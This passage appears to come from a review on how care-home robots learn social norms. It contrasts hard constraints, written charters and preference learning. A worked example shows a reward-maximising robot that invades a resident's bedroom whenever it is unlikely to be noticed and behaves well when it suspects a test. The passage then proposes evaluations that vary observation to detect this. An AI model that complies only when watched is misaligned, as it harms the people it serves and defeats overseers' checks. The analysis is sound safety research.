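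The usual proposal for keeping robots from following unjust norms is to set fixed limits that learned norms cannot override. Human societies already do something similar. In the United States, as the Knight First Amendment Institute agenda points out, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. Similarly, a care home could let residents decide who sits where but forbid the robot to assign chores by sex.

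Such a limit holds only if the robot applies it before adding up rewards and penalties. Suppose the designer instead sets a penalty of 50 points for unequal treatment and 5 for each complaint. Eleven complaints then total 55 points, so enough complaints from residents can still lead the robot to ask only women. If the robot first removes every forbidden action from its options, the number of complaints makes no difference.

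Someone still has to write the limits, and their list will also be incomplete, though a short list of grave wrongs can still be useful. A harder problem is that the people who write the limits may share the community's prejudices, just as many legal systems once protected slavery. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether the people affected should set an AI system's constraints or whether designers should defer to experts on moral questions. In the care home, a vote might preserve the custom that women clear the tables, while an outside expert might forbid harmless customs that residents enjoy.

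### Stated principles and individual preferences

Designers who set fixed limits for a robot could write down the rest of its values too. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against a written charter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that this makes a model's values easier to audit and revise. A resident's family could read the charter and object to a sentence in it, which they couldn't do with a norm the robot had picked up from months of complaints.

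Wynn and colleagues object that such methods aim at a fixed target while norms keep changing. But a fixed target is an advantage when a community's norms get worse, and the people who write a charter can revise it openly. Written principles also don't have to be rigid. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Anthropic's 2026 constitution says that rules are predictable but can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", whereas judgment can adapt to new situations. A robot that exercises judgment in an unfamiliar home still has to find out what the people there expect, so written principles and norm learning depend on each other more than their supporters sometimes suggest.

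Other researchers think AI systems should learn what individuals want. This would protect the woman who dislikes having the robot pass close behind her, even if nobody else supports her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a community's norms are more than the sum of its members' preferences, and that people form their preferences partly by considering how others will react. Leibo and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning assumes preferences are fixed, although people change their minds.

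These reasons support teaching a robot norms as well as preferences, but they don't justify ignoring preferences. A resident's dislike of being startled matters even if she acquired it from her neighbours. But a robot that serves only preferences has to combine them when residents want different things, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any way of doing so requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue.

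*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes its name from another option, *contractualism*, the view that rules are justified if the people they affect could reasonably agree to them. This handles the chores example better than norm learning does, because the women have an obvious reason to reject the arrangement even if they have never complained. But the robot would have to work out what people could agree to, which is much harder to check than what they complain about.

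### Following a norm or avoiding a sanction

Even if a norm is fair and the robot has learned it correctly, the robot may obey only when it expects to be caught. Suppose the quickest way to the laundry leads through a resident's bedroom, and residents object to robots entering while she is out. The shortcut gains the robot 2 points. A sanction costs it 5, but people notice only one trip in five. The expected cost is therefore

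0.2 × 5 = 1

and the robot comes out 1 point ahead on every trip. If it maximises reward, it will always take the shortcut. After 100 trips, it has invaded her privacy 100 times and the staff have heard about 20 of them.

A robot that follows the norm needs a reason to comply that doesn't depend on anyone noticing. Oldenburg and Tan's agents have one because they subtract a penalty for breaking a norm they believe in, whether or not anybody reacts. They multiply this penalty by the probability that the norm exists. The table compares the two kinds of robot, assuming that the norm-follower is certain of the norm and loses 4 points for breaking it.

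| Chance that someone notices | Expected sanction | Sanction-avoider's net gain | Norm-follower's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | −3 | −7 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 20% | 1 | +1 | −3 |
| 0% | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The sanction-avoider takes the shortcut whenever the chance of being noticed is below 40%. If it expects to be noticed on one trip in five, any sanction above 10 would deter it, but no sanction can deter it when it is sure that nobody will find out. The norm-follower stays out of the bedroom in every row. It would enter an unwatched room only if it thought the norm was less than 50% likely to exist, because the expected cost of breaking the norm would then be below 2.

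Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish normative *competence*, the ability to predict and avoid sanctions, from normative *compliance*, adherence to a norm even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A robot that follows norms only to avoid sanctions can be highly competent, and the better it predicts when people will notice, the more violations it can get away with. Wynn and colleagues warn that skill at picking up unspoken conventions could make deceptive conformity easier.

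In a test where sanctions are certain and public, as in the top row of the table, both robots would lose points by breaking the norm, so both comply and their scores look the same. NormGym has this limitation because Li and colleagues sanction every violation immediately and publicly, and their formal reward subtracts a penalty for each sanction the newcomer receives. Its scores measure how well a model discovers and applies a norm, as the researchers intended, but not whether the model would still follow the norm if nobody were looking.

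A better test would first teach the robot the norm with visible sanctions, then vary the chance that anyone notices a violation. The sanction-avoider would change its behaviour at 40%, and the norm-follower wouldn't. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly suggests measuring how strongly people's compliance depends on external rewards. The researchers could score the robot by what the Knight agenda calls *sanction regret*, the number of sanctionable acts it commits beyond what an established community member would, whether or not anyone punishes them. If an established member would never use the shortcut, the robot's 100 trips would add 100 to this count, although only 20 drew a complaint.

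The test would need some controls:

- **The robot may think the norm has lapsed.** If it breaks the norm and nobody objects, it could reasonably take the silence as approval. The researchers should therefore make clear that nobody could have seen the violation, which leaves the silence without meaning.
- **It may avoid bedrooms out of habit.** It should also visit a home where residents allow the shortcut. A robot that follows norms would use it there.
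- **It may suspect a test.** A sanction-avoider that believes the researchers are watching will behave well. Taking the shortcut is therefore strong evidence against the robot, while staying out is weaker evidence in its favour.

Sanction regret also requires someone who knows how every act should be classified. That is easy in a simulation, where the researchers wrote the norm, but much harder in a real home.

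### From etiquette to weightier values

Passing such a test on bedrooms and chairs wouldn't show how a robot would handle more serious matters, partly because the residents' agreement doesn't always make an answer correct. If they all want the chair by the door kept empty, good manners require keeping it empty, but their agreement doesn't settle whether women should do the clearing up. Leibo and colleagues would object to such a sharp distinction, since they doubt that anyone can judge a community's standards from outside all communities. But even someone who shares that doubt can compare the custom with the residents' other standards, such as treating one another as equals.

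Mistakes about weighty values are also rarer, which makes them harder to learn from and harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a robot makes a mistake in fewer than one case in ten, its operator needs to see about 30 cases in a row without one. For fewer than one in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000. A robot that makes ten deliveries a day would reach 3,000 in 300 days. But suppose that twice a year a resident confides to the robot that a relative is taking her money. Collecting 3,000 such cases in one home would take 1,500 years. Many homes could pool their records, but their norms would differ.

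The harm each mistake does also matters. In NormGym, models learned most from their own violations, and Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept that an agent can't avoid some violations if breaking a rule is the only way to discover it. Such a violation is tolerable when it involves a television. But if the robot tells the accused relative what the resident confided, it can't take the words back, and an apology won't protect the resident.

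In the earlier delivery calculation, with 8 points to gain and 20 to lose, the robot should go round if the chance of a violation is above 40%. With 1,000 points to lose, that threshold falls to 0.8%. A robot can't estimate such small probabilities from a few frowns, so in these cases it should follow a stated rule or ask someone before it acts.

Some skills a robot learns from etiquette, such as working out who is upset and which act upset them, might still be useful for other values. But the evidence for transfer is weak even between trivial norms. In NormGym, training a small model on some arbitrary norms helped it only a little with others, and Li and colleagues did not test whether such training helps with privacy or fairness. A bad result on etiquette is probably more informative than a good one, because a robot that misreads six people complaining about a blocked screen is unlikely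 to do better with a frightened resident who says very little.

Trivial norms could also provide a safe way to check for compliance, because breaking one would harm nobody. Staff could give the robot something to gain by parking where the chair by the door stands, then leave it alone in the common room before supper and see whether it moves the chair. If it moved the chair whenever the room was empty, they would have good reason not to trust it with residents' secrets. If it left the chair alone, they would know only that it obeys a rule when breaking it gains 2 points, and it might still break one to gain 200.
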